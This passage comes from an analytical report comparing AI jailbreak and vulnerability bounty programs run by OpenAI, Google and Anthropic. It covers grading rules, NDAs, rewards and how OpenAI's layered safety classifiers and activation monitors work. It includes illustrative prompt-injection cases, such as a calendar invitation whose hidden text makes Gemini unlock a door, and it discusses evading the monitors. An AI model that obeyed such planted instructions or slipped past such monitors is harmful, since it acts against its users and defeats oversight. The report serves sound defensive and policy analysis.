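A participant had to find one prompt that got every question answered, starting from a "clean chat", a new conversation with no earlier messages. Many jailbreaks work gradually. Someone who wants a chatbot to swear might first chat about sailing, then ask for a story about pirates, and only later ask for the pirates' exact words. The clean-chat rule excluded this method unless the participant could fit all the steps into one prompt. Because that prompt also had to work for every question, a pirate scene that produced only one swear word out of ten would not win.

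The published rule doesn't specify whether the participant pastes the prompt into a fresh chat for each question or has to get all the answers in one chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its report on that model's abilities and safety tests, describes the task as solving the challenges with "a single jailbreak strategy". A strategy might allow small changes to the prompt between questions, which a single-prompt rule would not. In its 2025 demo, Anthropic called a jailbreak that needed such changes borderline universal.

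OpenAI has also not published how detailed an answer must be. The required level of detail can decide the result, since stricter grading lowered the top scores in Anthropic's 2024 round.

From the GPT-5 round on, OpenAI also required the prompt to work "without prompting moderation". It did not define the phrase in its announcements, but presumably meant that its automated monitors must not flag or block the exchange. Tests before GPT-5.5's release suggest that evading these monitors is harder than getting the model to answer. Persistent expert red-teamers could get the model itself to give dangerous biological answers, but a safety classifier caught the important jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, the full system with its final settings blocked every serious biological jailbreak that the testers had found and verified.

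OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the monitors in more detail. A fast classifier flags messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which classifies the kind of help the answer would give and blocks the most dangerous kinds. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, also have a classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity looks suspicious, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it can continue.

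The third model, Luna, does not have this additional classifier. OpenAI named only "GPT-5.6" in its bounty announcement, so it is unclear whether participants may choose Luna. If so, a successful jailbreak of Luna might reveal little about Sol, the most capable of the three.

### From ten questions to five

If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of getting an acceptable answer to each question, its chance of clearing all the questions is about 11% with ten questions (0.8^10) and 33% with five (0.8^5). On these assumptions, halving the number of questions makes the prompt about three times as likely to win.

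The effect is larger for weaker jailbreaks:

| Chance of success on each question | Chance of clearing ten | Chance of clearing five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% |

A shorter test therefore helps unreliable jailbreaks the most. That may be reasonable if OpenAI wants to hear about them early, although it can already pay smaller sums for partial success.

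The calculation assumes that the five questions were as hard as the ten. If they were harder, and the prompt's chance on each fell from 80% to 64%, its chance of clearing all five would be 11%, the same as for ten questions at 80%. Stricter grading could have the same effect. OpenAI has not published the questions or the grading rules, and it changed the subject and the product at the same time. One prompt can probably cover five questions on biology more easily than ten on biology and chemistry, but a coding application may respond to that prompt differently from a chatbot.

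The assumption that success on each question is independent is also doubtful. A universal jailbreak exploits a weakness that affects many questions, so a prompt that works on the first will probably work on the second. If success on one question guaranteed success on all of them, the prompt would have an 80% chance of succeeding on every question, whether there were five or ten.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples in a deliberately difficult test set. That average does not measure how hard it is for an attacker to find wording that makes the monitors fail every time. If misses were random, the chance of missing five dangerous exchanges in a row would be about one in 2.6 million, but with such wording the monitors would miss all five.

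Participants can presumably also try more than once, since OpenAI's published terms do not mention a limit on attempts. Repeating a prompt can help because chatbots vary their answers. If each run were independent, ten runs of the 80% prompt would give a 68% chance of clearing ten questions in at least one run, and a 98% chance of clearing five. OpenAI may guard against lucky runs, since the GPT-5.5 system card describes the target as a "reproducible" jailbreak.

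If OpenAI changed nothing else, cutting the number of questions made the test easier. But without the questions or results, nobody outside the program can tell whether the GPT-5.5 round was easier overall than the GPT-5 round.

### Testing models already in use

OpenAI announced its rounds for models it had already released, whereas Anthropic's 2024 participants attacked a prototype that no customer was using. OpenAI said this explicitly for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and said the GPT-5.5 round was meant to find out whether a universal jailbreak existed "after deployment", so that it could respond quickly. This is the largest difference from Anthropic's original design, but the gap had narrowed by the time of OpenAI's first round, because Anthropic had moved its own bounty to a released model, Claude Opus 4, two months earlier.

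OpenAI's participants test a released model, which is a more realistic target than Anthropic's prototype. The prototype was too strict for everyday use, so its success against jailbreaks was weak evidence of what a usable product could withstand. OpenAI's participants face the same safeguards as its customers. If a large, skilled group failed to break them, that would be better evidence about the product than a similar result with a prototype.

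When testers work on a released product, any jailbreak they find may already work for everyone else. Testing of ChatGPT agent began 12 days after OpenAI announced the round, when the product was already in use. An attacker with an account could have searched for the same jailbreak during those 12 days and had no reason to report it. Testing a prototype gives the developer a chance to fix the weakness before it can do harm.

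OpenAI relies on other testers for that earlier stage. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it had four private red-teaming organizations look for universal jailbreaks for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026. Unlike real attackers, they could read the monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers labeled each exchange as they worked. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all their findings before release. It also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common AI processor.

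The bounty's published terms do not offer participants any such view of the monitors. If participants work through the ordinary product, their position is much like an outside attacker's. They are likely to find fewer weaknesses than red-teamers with special access, but their results show more directly what an attacker could do.

A jailbreak bounty can also cover what some outside tests of biological risk leave out. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 before its release and found its guardrails stronger than those of OpenAI's previous leading model. But SecureBio did not systematically test the guardrails against jailbreaks and was unsure whether they would stop a highly motivated user.

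In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and says it wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to find them. By that standard, a single successful jailbreak would not mean that the safeguards had failed, and it would matter a great deal how long the winner took to find it.

### No published results

OpenAI does not appear to have published results or payments from any of the four rounds. There is no public count of participants, attempts or hours worked, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone cleared all the questions.

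OpenAI's system cards do not give the bounty's results. The GPT-5.5 card came out on the day applications opened, so it could only describe the bounty's purpose. The GPT-5.6 card followed 11 weeks later, while testing of GPT-5.5 was still under way. Its sections on biology and jailbreak testing report findings from automated searches and other outside testers, but none from the bounty. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cited "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as part of its evidence that the model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That testing may have included the bounty, but the phrase does not show what participants contributed.

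The change in rewards is weak evidence that nobody had won by July 2026. In April, OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and that reward was still on offer when OpenAI doubled it in July. But the July announcement refers to the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and omits the word "first", so OpenAI may have paid one winner and then decided to pay others. It may also have raised the reward because GPT-5.6 was harder to break, or because too few people had taken part.

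Outsiders can learn much less from these rounds than from Anthropic's because OpenAI has not said how they turned out. Anthropic published enough about its 2024 round for readers to calculate an upper limit on the success rate and see how the grading had distorted the scores. OpenAI's public record would look the same if every participant had failed or if several had succeeded and OpenAI had quietly blocked their methods.

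A wish to avoid bad publicity cannot fully explain this, because OpenAI has published unflattering results from other tests. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards with six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. Before the release of GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

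### The dispute over NDAs

In the first three rounds, OpenAI applied the NDA to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Prompts and completions are the jailbreaks and the model's answers. Taken literally, "findings" and "communications" would also stop a participant from revealing that a jailbreak existed, how long it took to find, or that OpenAI had rejected the report. OpenAI also required an NDA in the round it announced in July 2026, but the announcement does not list what the NDA covers. None of the announcements gives an end date for the duty of confidentiality.

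Critics of this kind of arrangement want developers to share what outsiders find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that flaw reporting for AI systems lags far behind that for software security. It calls on developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and to protect the researchers legally. It also proposes a system that passes each report to everyone it may affect, because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's.

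A serious objection to OpenAI's terms is that the NDA could leave other companies' models open to a jailbreak that OpenAI has already paid to learn about. If a participant finds a prompt that works on GPT-5.6 and suspects that it would also work on a model from Google or Anthropic, the participant cannot warn either company unless the NDA has an exception. OpenAI could pass on the warning itself, but its published terms don't commit it to doing so.

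Secrecy also makes it harder to hold OpenAI to account. Katie Moussouris's 2023 objection to the confidentiality rule in OpenAI's security bounty applies here too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's worry that developers downgrade reports also applies, because a participant under an NDA cannot ask anyone else to check the grade.

The case for secrecy is stronger for biology jailbreaks than for most software vulnerabilities. A successful jailbreak may produce instructions that help someone make a weapon, so publishing the model's answers alone could be dangerous. If the prompt were published, attackers could immediately use it against a model that is already public. Even after OpenAI had blocked the prompt, it could show them where to start looking for variants.

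Keeping one more prompt secret may protect less than it seems to, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave traced many universal jailbreaks to public techniques that attackers can already start from. Secrecy still helps, because a prompt that has gotten a model to answer OpenAI's own biology questions without triggering the monitors would save an attacker the work of finding and testing one.

These arguments justify keeping the prompts and completions from the public, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping them from other developers. Longpre and colleagues want reports to reach the people affected, and that can happen in confidence. Each additional recipient could leak the prompt, so sharing requires careful handling. A company may also not want its rivals to know how its safeguards failed, but that is a commercial interest, and the danger of biological weapons does not make it a stronger reason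 for secrecy.

The safety case for withholding summary results is even weaker. If OpenAI reported, for example, that 60 people had worked for 2,000 hours and found one universal jailbreak, which it had since blocked, an attacker would learn almost nothing useful. The report might encourage some people to try, but OpenAI has already said publicly that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and has disclosed that experts found some within hours.

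Anthropic's bounties show that a company can require secrecy from participants and still publish results. Anthropic ran its invitation-only rounds on HackerOne, where private programs prohibit disclosure by default. The exact terms do not appear to be public, but participants probably worked under restrictions similar to OpenAI's. The public learned far more from Anthropic's bounties than from OpenAI's because Anthropic released the results itself.

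SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that an outside group can also publish a weakness in biology safeguards without explaining how to exploit it. SecureBio first received the OpenAI model on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before its release. In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers turned off, an early variant of the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

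SecureBio published its account on December 2, 15 days after the model's release. It described what kind of request had exposed the weakness, which layer of protection had failed and whether the repair had worked. The case differs from the bounty because SecureBio was testing the model's own refusals with a safeguard deliberately removed, and it had found no way past the complete system. A universal jailbreak for a released model would call for more caution and perhaps a longer delay, but the same kind of account could still be published once OpenAI had blocked the method.

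The critics' case also concerns people outside the program. Accepted participants presumably have permission to request answers that OpenAI normally forbids, but researchers who are turned down or refuse to sign the NDA do not. OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that repeatedly seek practical help with dangerous biology, and its monitors cannot easily distinguish an independent researcher from an attacker. HackerOne's 2026 safe harbor for AI research protects people only where a company adopts it, and OpenAI's biology bounty announcements do not mention any safe harbor. These researchers may have to promise to keep their findings secret if they want to test OpenAI's biology safeguards lawfully and without losing their accounts.

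## Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program

Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025, mainly to pay people who find ways to make its AI products act against their users. Unlike the biology bounties, the program is public, covers many kinds of flaw, and pays nothing for a jailbreak, however dangerous the model's answer.

Google began paying for reports of AI flaws in October 2023, through its abuse bounty. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced that Google had moved these flaws to the new program, which has a single set of rules. Before the move, a weakness in Gemini, Google's main AI model and chatbot, might have counted as abuse or as an ordinary security flaw, each with its own reward table. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, one panel now reviews all reports and pays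 the highest amount either table allows.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that the program covers a flaw if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw. An ordinary stored XSS flaw on the Gemini website would presumably still go to Google's general security bounty, because an attacker could exploit it without involving the model.

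### Flaws and products in scope

Google's 2023 criteria sorted AI flaws mainly by the attacker's technique, such as a prompt attack or tampering with training data. The 2025 rules sort them by what the attacker achieves, so a researcher who hijacks someone's assistant doesn't have to classify the method. The table takes its account of the flaws and the largest rewards from SecurityWeek, and the lower limits from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

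| Category | What the attacker does | Highest reward before multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Makes an AI product change a victim's account or data, with clear harm to security | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones, $10,000 in others |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Makes an AI product leak a victim's sensitive information without permission | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
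| Phishing enablement | Plants web code on a Google-branded page that other users see without a warning that a user wrote it | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Copies a confidential model's complete parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to the material that a victim's AI product relies on | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Obtains restricted data that is not sensitive for security | Less than $5,000 |
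| Unauthorized product use | Turns on features on Google's servers without authorization | Less than $5,000 |
| Denial of service | Persistently stops an AI product from working for other users | Less than $5,000 |

The flagship products are Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, which include Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard products include the less central Workspace applications, the coding agent Jules, and AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. Most other Google products with AI features fall into the lowest tier.

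A stranger's email with hidden instructions could fit several rows. If the instructions made Gmail's assistant delete the victim's messages, the flaw would be a rogue action, worth up to $20,000. If they made it send the messages to the stranger, the flaw would be data exfiltration, worth up to $15,000. The penguin joke would earn nothing because it neither harms the victim nor reveals a secret.

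The top rewards are close to what Google pays for older kinds of flaw. In early 2025, Google's general security bounty offered $20,000 for cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in a victim's browser, on its most sensitive sites, $15,000 on the next most sensitive and $10,000 on ordinary ones. Google therefore pays about as much for a hijacked assistant as for cross-site scripting, which makes sense because both let an attacker act with the victim's access.

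The $5,000 limit for model theft looks very low for a leading model's weights. Someone who reached the weights by breaking into one of Google's servers could presumably earn much more under the general rules, which offered up to $101,010 for running code on a server. The lower limit may be meant for extracting a model's parameters by querying it, but $5,000 would still be very little for a complete copy.

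### A $30,000 reward, step by step

Suppose an attacker sends a calendar invitation with an instruction hidden in its description. When the victim asks the Gemini app what is on the calendar that day, Gemini reads the invitation, follows the instruction and unlocks the victim's front door through a smart lock. A researcher could demonstrate the attack with two accounts and their own smart lock.

The Gemini app is a flagship product and unlocking the door is a rogue action, so the starting point is $20,000. The panel then adjusts the amount for the quality of the report. Infosecurity Magazine says the AI program uses the same multipliers as Google's other bounties, and the general rules of early 2025 had three:

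| Quality of the report | Multiplier | Reward for the unlocked door |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | $10,000 |
| Good: clear steps, a working demonstration and an account of the harm | 1 | $20,000 |
| Exceptional: all of that, an analysis of the underlying cause and a proposed fix or effective mitigation | 1.5 | $30,000 |

To earn the full $30,000, the researcher might explain that Gemini treats the text of an invitation as if the user had written it, and propose that Gemini ask for confirmation before unlocking a door. This analysis can help Google find other routes for the same attack, such as a shared document.

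Particle.news reports that Google also has a multiplier for novelty. An exceptional report already reaches $30,000 through quality alone, so novelty can't raise the reward further unless Google exceeds its stated maximum. Novelty could raise the reward for a good report. For example, a multiplier of 1.25 would raise the reward for the unlocked-door attack from $20,000 to $25,000. A comparable attack on a standard product such as Jules starts at $15,000 and would earn $22,500 with an exceptional report.

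The general rules also let the panel reduce a reward if the attacker needs prior access to something belonging to the victim, or if the victim has to take an active part in the attack. For example, the researcher would probably receive less if the victim had to tap "yes" when Gemini asked whether to unlock the door. The panel has complete discretion over the final amount.

Google requires much less of participants under its general terms than OpenAI does in its biology bounties. Researchers must test only on their own accounts, and Google does not pay people in Russia or in places under sanctions. The general terms do not require an NDA. Google asks for reasonable notice before a researcher publishes, and usually refuses to pay anyone who publishes before it has had a chance to fix the flaw.

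### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google groups jailbreaks with two other "content-related issues" that it does not pay for. One is direct prompt injection, in which users write prompts that override the product's instructions in their own conversations. The other is alignment issues, in which a model behaves in ways its maker did not intend, for example by deceiving a user when no attacker is involved.

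SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both list "prompt injections" among the exclusions without distinguishing the two kinds. This is misleading because an injection planted by a stranger is one of the main ways to cause a rogue action. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a spring 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the rules more accurately. It gives prompt injection as an example of how to cause a rogue action, and a calendar invitation as a way to manipulate someone else's AI product.

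Google says it excludes content problems because they need long-term work on trends across many reports, while the program is meant to pay promptly for individual reports. Kotsovinos and Flynn direct users to the feedback tools inside each product, which record details such as the model's version and the context of the conversation. Google's safety teams use this information to diagnose the behavior and then retrain the model.

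Google has a good reason not to offer an open bounty for every bad answer. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something false or rude, and thousands of people might report that one swore while playing a pirate. Google would have to judge each report separately, even though the useful information might be that the same failure was becoming more common.

The argument is much weaker against a narrow test for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2024 round produced 113 reports, few enough for a company to examine each one closely, and the answers to a fixed set of questions determined how much each one earned. Google's panel already makes more complicated judgments when it assesses a report on a hijacked assistant, because it weighs the product affected, the harm and the quality of the report.

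Recording the details is also less of an obstacle in a narrow test, because the company running it chooses the model and can log every exchange, which would give it more context than an ordinary feedback report. The company also doesn't need to wait for a trend. Anthropic, for example, can retrain its classifiers in response to a single jailbreak.

Google would still have reasons to hesitate over a jailbreak bounty. Someone has to write the dangerous questions, decide how much detail counts as an answer and vet the participants. A narrow test also reveals little about everyday failures, which the feedback tools are better suited to catching. These drawbacks do not support Google's claim that the bounty format is unsuitable, and Google could run a private test alongside its feedback system.

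### What Google uses instead

Google does not appear to have run a private jailbreak bounty for Gemini. It could have run one without announcing it, as Anthropic did with its first model safety program. But Google's public descriptions of its AI bounty and hacking events focus on security and abuse, and it consistently tells people to report jailbreaks through in-product feedback.

Feedback is open to far more people than an invitation-only bounty and probably costs much less per report. If many users flag the same bad answer after an update, Google can see that the update caused a problem. A researcher can also report a jailbreak this way without applying to a program or signing an NDA.

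However, feedback has serious weaknesses as a way to find universal jailbreaks. Participants in one of Anthropic's rounds reported spending about 27 hours on each universal jailbreak they found. Few people will do that much work unpaid, and those who do might prefer to publish, keep or sell the method instead of reporting it. A flagged answer also records a failure in only one conversation, so Google's staff would have to test the prompt on other dangerous questions to learn whether it worked on all of them.

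Google's closest equivalent to the private jailbreak bounties is bugSWAT, a series of invitation-only events where researchers attack its products and report what they find. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the April 2025 event in Tokyo as the first dedicated to AI. Researchers there filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. AI was one of several targets at an October 2025 event in Mexico City, where 38 researchers filed 107 reports over three days, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*.

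These events show that Google is willing to pay selected researchers well for intensive work on AI. The Tokyo rewards alone totaled more than four times the $95,000 that Anthropic paid in its 2024 jailbreak round, so cost probably isn't what prevents Google from running a similar round. Google has used the events for agent abuse and conventional flaws instead.

### Complaints about scope and rewards

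The Effective Altruism Forum post calls all three companies' bounties too narrow and unambitious, and says Google should probably pay for jailbreaks that produce dangerous information. It argues that a company's own tests will miss some unusual cases, and that many people already look for jailbreaks and post them on social media for fun. Payment would give them a reason to tell the company. A single report could be valuable even if the jailbreak rarely worked, because a terrorist group would need it to succeed only once.

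The post does not answer Google's objection that paying for individual reports is the wrong format for content problems. It also proposes rewarding almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and that users could not reasonably have avoided. This is much broader than a universal-jailbreak test, and Google would find it hard to judge consistently. A reward limited to universal jailbreaks on weapons would address the post's most serious concern without requiring Google to grade every harmful answer.

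The post also calls for higher maximum rewards for exceptionally dangerous findings, such as a model that guides a novice through the whole process of making a weapon. It gives Google's maximum as $20,000, which leaves out the multipliers. With them, the maximum is $30,000, still less than the top rewards in the jailbreak bounties, which are $35,000 at Anthropic and, since July 2026, $50,000 at OpenAI. The programs reward very different work, though, and a researcher can earn a reward from Google for each separate flaw they report.

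In early 2025, an exceptional report on how to run code on one of Google's most important servers could earn $151,515, about five times the AI program's maximum. Some difference is reasonable, because a compromised server can expose many people at once, while the calendar attack requires sending an invitation to each victim. But a hijacked assistant can do more damage as people connect it to their locks, payments and work accounts, so a maximum based on cross-site scripting may eventually look too low.

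The post also suggests that companies publish examples of the reports they have accepted and rejected, with the reasons and the amounts paid, so that researchers can judge what is worth their time. This would take Google little effort. Google allows researchers to write up flaws themselves, and some have, but those accounts mostly cover successes. Someone deciding whether to spend a week on a possible flaw would learn as much from the rejections.

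### What Google has paid

Google's early rewards for AI flaws were modest. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google security engineering managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett calling the 2023 extension of the abuse bounty "a huge success". In its first year, the extension drew more than 150 reports and paid just over $55,000 in rewards, according to Google (2025), and one report in six led to important improvements.

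The events paid far more for each report:

| Source of the reports | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of AI rewards | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | About $370 |
| An earlier bugSWAT event on language-model products | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| Tokyo event, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |

The averages are rough. The first may be low partly because many of the 150 reports earned nothing, and the reports from Google's events were probably better because Google chose the researchers. Researchers at the earlier event later published accounts of their work, including one on using a prompt injection to steal data from Bard, as Google then called its chatbot.

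When Google launched the new program, it said it had already paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, that total covers the period since October 2023, when AI rewards began under the abuse bounty. Google did not say whether the total included the $400,000 from Tokyo, and the published figures do not fit a simple yes or no.

If the total included all the Tokyo money, the $55,000 earned by ordinary reports in the first year would bring it to at least $455,000, before counting the earlier event or any other reward in 2025. "Over $430,000" could still be literally true, but it would be an odd description of a much larger sum.

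Leaving out the Tokyo money altogether creates a larger gap. heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* reports that Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, including $390,000 through the new program. If Tokyo accounted for $400,000 of the remaining $500,000, only about $100,000 went to other AI rewards. Adding the first year's $55,000 and the earlier event's $87,000 gives about $242,000, well short of $430,000.

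The $890,000 almost certainly includes the Tokyo rewards. Otherwise, Google would have paid about $500,000 for other AI flaws in 2025 outside the new program, more than the total it had announced for the previous two years. The $430,000 therefore most likely includes part of the Tokyo money. Google may have calculated that figure before the panel had settled every reward. Its total for the Mexico City event rose similarly, from $458,000 in the first announcement to $566,000 in the annual review. Adding $430,000 and $400,000 would probably count some rewards twice.

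News reports also disagree about how much the new program paid in its first three months. heise gives $390,000, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000, though both report the same annual total. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the entire $890,000 to the new program, which cannot be right if that sum includes rewards from an event held six months before the launch.

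Even by the lower figure, Google's rate of payment rose sharply, to at least $350,000 in about three months from the roughly $430,000 it reported for the previous two years. Higher rewards probably contributed, since the abuse bounty had paid no more than $13,337 for a flaw. Some of the increase may also come from the Mexico City event, which coincided with the launch and included AI products. Without a count of reports, it is impossible to tell how much ordinary participation grew.

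### The rules in 2026 and the flood of AI-written reports

The program's rules appear to have changed little since the launch. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes the same main categories and $20,000 base reward about half a year later, and Google does not appear to have announced a major revision by December 2026. As far as Google's public statements show, the program still excludes jailbreaks. By the end of 2025, Google had added rewards for flaws in AI features to its separate bounty for the Chrome browser.

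AI has affected some of Google's other bounties much more, because people now use it to find flaws and write reports. In 2026 SecurityWeek reported that Google was changing its Chrome rewards and phasing out some bonuses it had introduced a year earlier, after a surge in AI-driven submissions. Google expected some individual payments to fall, but it still expected its total payments for the year to exceed the 2025 record of $17.1 million.

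The open-source bounty, which covers software whose code Google publishes, had more serious trouble. In March, Google warned about a massive increase in AI-generated reports, some of which described imaginary flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). By early October it had temporarily stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products. Invalid reports had overwhelmed the reviewers, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

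Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, also describes Google's suspension of its open-source program. Google does not appear to have extended the suspension to its AI program or changed that program's rules because of such reports.

The AI program may be better protected from false AI-generated reports for now. Anyone can download open-source code, run a model on it and submit whatever flaws the model reports. A report on a rogue action has to show a clear threat, and Google requires the researcher to verify it first. A reviewer can check whether the invitation unlocks the door, but may need hours to rule out an invented flaw in a large body of code. This protection will weaken if people use AI agents to test Google's products automatically and submit large numbers of trivial but genuine flaws.

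The volume of reports also strengthens Google's case against a public jailbreak bounty. A model can produce thousands of variations on a prompt, and many might work well enough to need human review. A private program limits the number of reports by accepting them only from selected participants, and a fixed set of questions lets an automatic grader reject most failed attempts before anyone reads them.

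## The public programs OpenAI and Anthropic opened in 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each opened a public bounty program that, like Google's, excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's program pays mostly for ways to turn its AI agents against the people using them. Anthropic's pays for flaws in its software and infrastructure, which it had previously rewarded only through a private program.

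### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Bugcrowd hosts both this program and OpenAI's security bounty. OpenAI can move reports between the two, so a researcher who picks the wrong one does not necessarily lose the reward.

Much of the program concerns agents, AI products that take actions for a user, such as the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. A researcher can earn a reward for planting text that makes someone else's agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The email with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox would fit this description. OpenAI also pays if one of its agents can perform a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. Other harmful actions count if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm".

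The program also covers the links between agents and other software. Quinn explains in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets agents connect to email, databases and file storage. A researcher might find that a badly configured link lets an attacker act under someone else's account. Researchers who test MCP links must also obey the terms of the outside services involved.

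A second group of rewards covers leaks of OpenAI's secrets, including proprietary information about how its models reason. As with a jailbreak, a user could extract this information in a private chat without harming other users. OpenAI pays for these reports anyway, presumably because the information belongs to OpenAI. Google made a similar exception in 2023 for hidden prompts that contain sensitive information.

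The third group covers ways around OpenAI's account controls, such as defeating its defenses against automated use, faking the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or evading a ban. For example, if OpenAI bans someone who keeps asking for help with a dangerous virus, the program might pay for a way around the ban, but not for the jailbreak that person used. Quinn also lists bugs that give users access to data beyond their permissions, but OpenAI assigns those to its security bounty.

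### Why "safety" mostly means agent abuse

People who work on AI safety often use the term for a model's own behavior, such as giving dangerous answers or pursuing goals its maker did not intend. OpenAI's program is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that a flaw qualifies only if it lies in the design or implementation of an active product, an attacker can use it to cause material harm, and there are clear steps for dealing with it.

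The second condition seems to exclude an agent that deletes its user's files by mistake, since there is no attacker. The third excludes most jailbreaks because they have no direct fix, as OpenAI had argued in 2023. OpenAI told researchers that "the goal of this program is to reward for bug fixes" and that it could not pay for suggestions for general improvements.

OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks, which it says "are out of scope for this program". It adds that "we periodically run private bug bounty campaigns focused on certain harm types", citing the biology rounds for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Researchers are invited to apply when such campaigns arise. This helps people who want to look for a biology jailbreak, but is much less useful to someone who has already found a jailbreak on another subject, because there may be no campaign to join.

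### The 50% rule and the $7,500 ceiling

OpenAI accepts a prompt injection report only if the attack works at least half the time. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt can vary, so a reviewer needs an attack that succeeds fairly often to confirm that it is real and, later, that a fix has worked.

However, OpenAI's rule is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a malicious email hijacks an agent 30% of the time. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends the same person five such emails has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^5). An attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 people would hijack about 300 agents. The rule would exclude this attack, even though it could do far more damage than one that always works but only in an unusual setup.

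OpenAI's announcement also does not specify how many times a researcher or reviewer should run the test. With ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and appearing to qualify, while one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of failing to qualify. With 100 attempts, those chances fall to about 3% and 2%.

The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and recommend clear steps for dealing with it. OpenAI decides the final amount.

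Google's rewards for a hijacked agent in its most important products start at $20,000, so OpenAI's maximum looks low. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI could transfer a serious hijacking report to its security bounty, which pays much more. But OpenAI has not explained when a hijacking counts as a security flaw, so researchers cannot easily predict which maximum will apply.

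### Anthropic's public security bounty

Anthropic published the rules of its public bounty on HackerOne on May 7, 2026. The same day, it closed its vulnerability disclosure program and directed new reports to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The older program took reports of technical flaws in Anthropic's websites and applications, but its rules did not offer payment.

Anthropic offers the bounty for "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". Exclusions include denial-of-service attacks, social engineering, and theoretical problems the researcher cannot demonstrate. Anthropic may also reject false or theoretical reports generated by an automated scanner or an AI.

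Severity presumably determines most payments, as it does in other bounties, but Anthropic also distinguishes between core and non-core flaws. It treats any flaw in a beta or research preview as non-core for the first month after release. It also treats flaws in its automated GitHub workflows as non-core unless the researcher can show that they affect something core. The written rules specify only two amounts, both discretionary: $100 for a report that leads Anthropic to describe a security risk in its documentation, and $100 for a flaw that Anthropic gets an outside company to fix. Anthropic may therefore pay for a report that leads only to a change in documentation, whereas OpenAI's safety program would probably treat such a report as a general improvement.

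Anthropic pays only once for several flaws with the same cause. This rule is sensible for software, where repairing one faulty function can fix problems on a dozen pages. It would be much harder to apply to jailbreaks, because most role-play prompts might share a cause, and a researcher who found a new kind could reasonably object to getting nothing.

#### Disclosure and safe harbor

Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the rules forbid researchers to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission, and set no deadline for Anthropic to give it. That requirement could well override HackerOne's 180-day rule for companies that do not reply.

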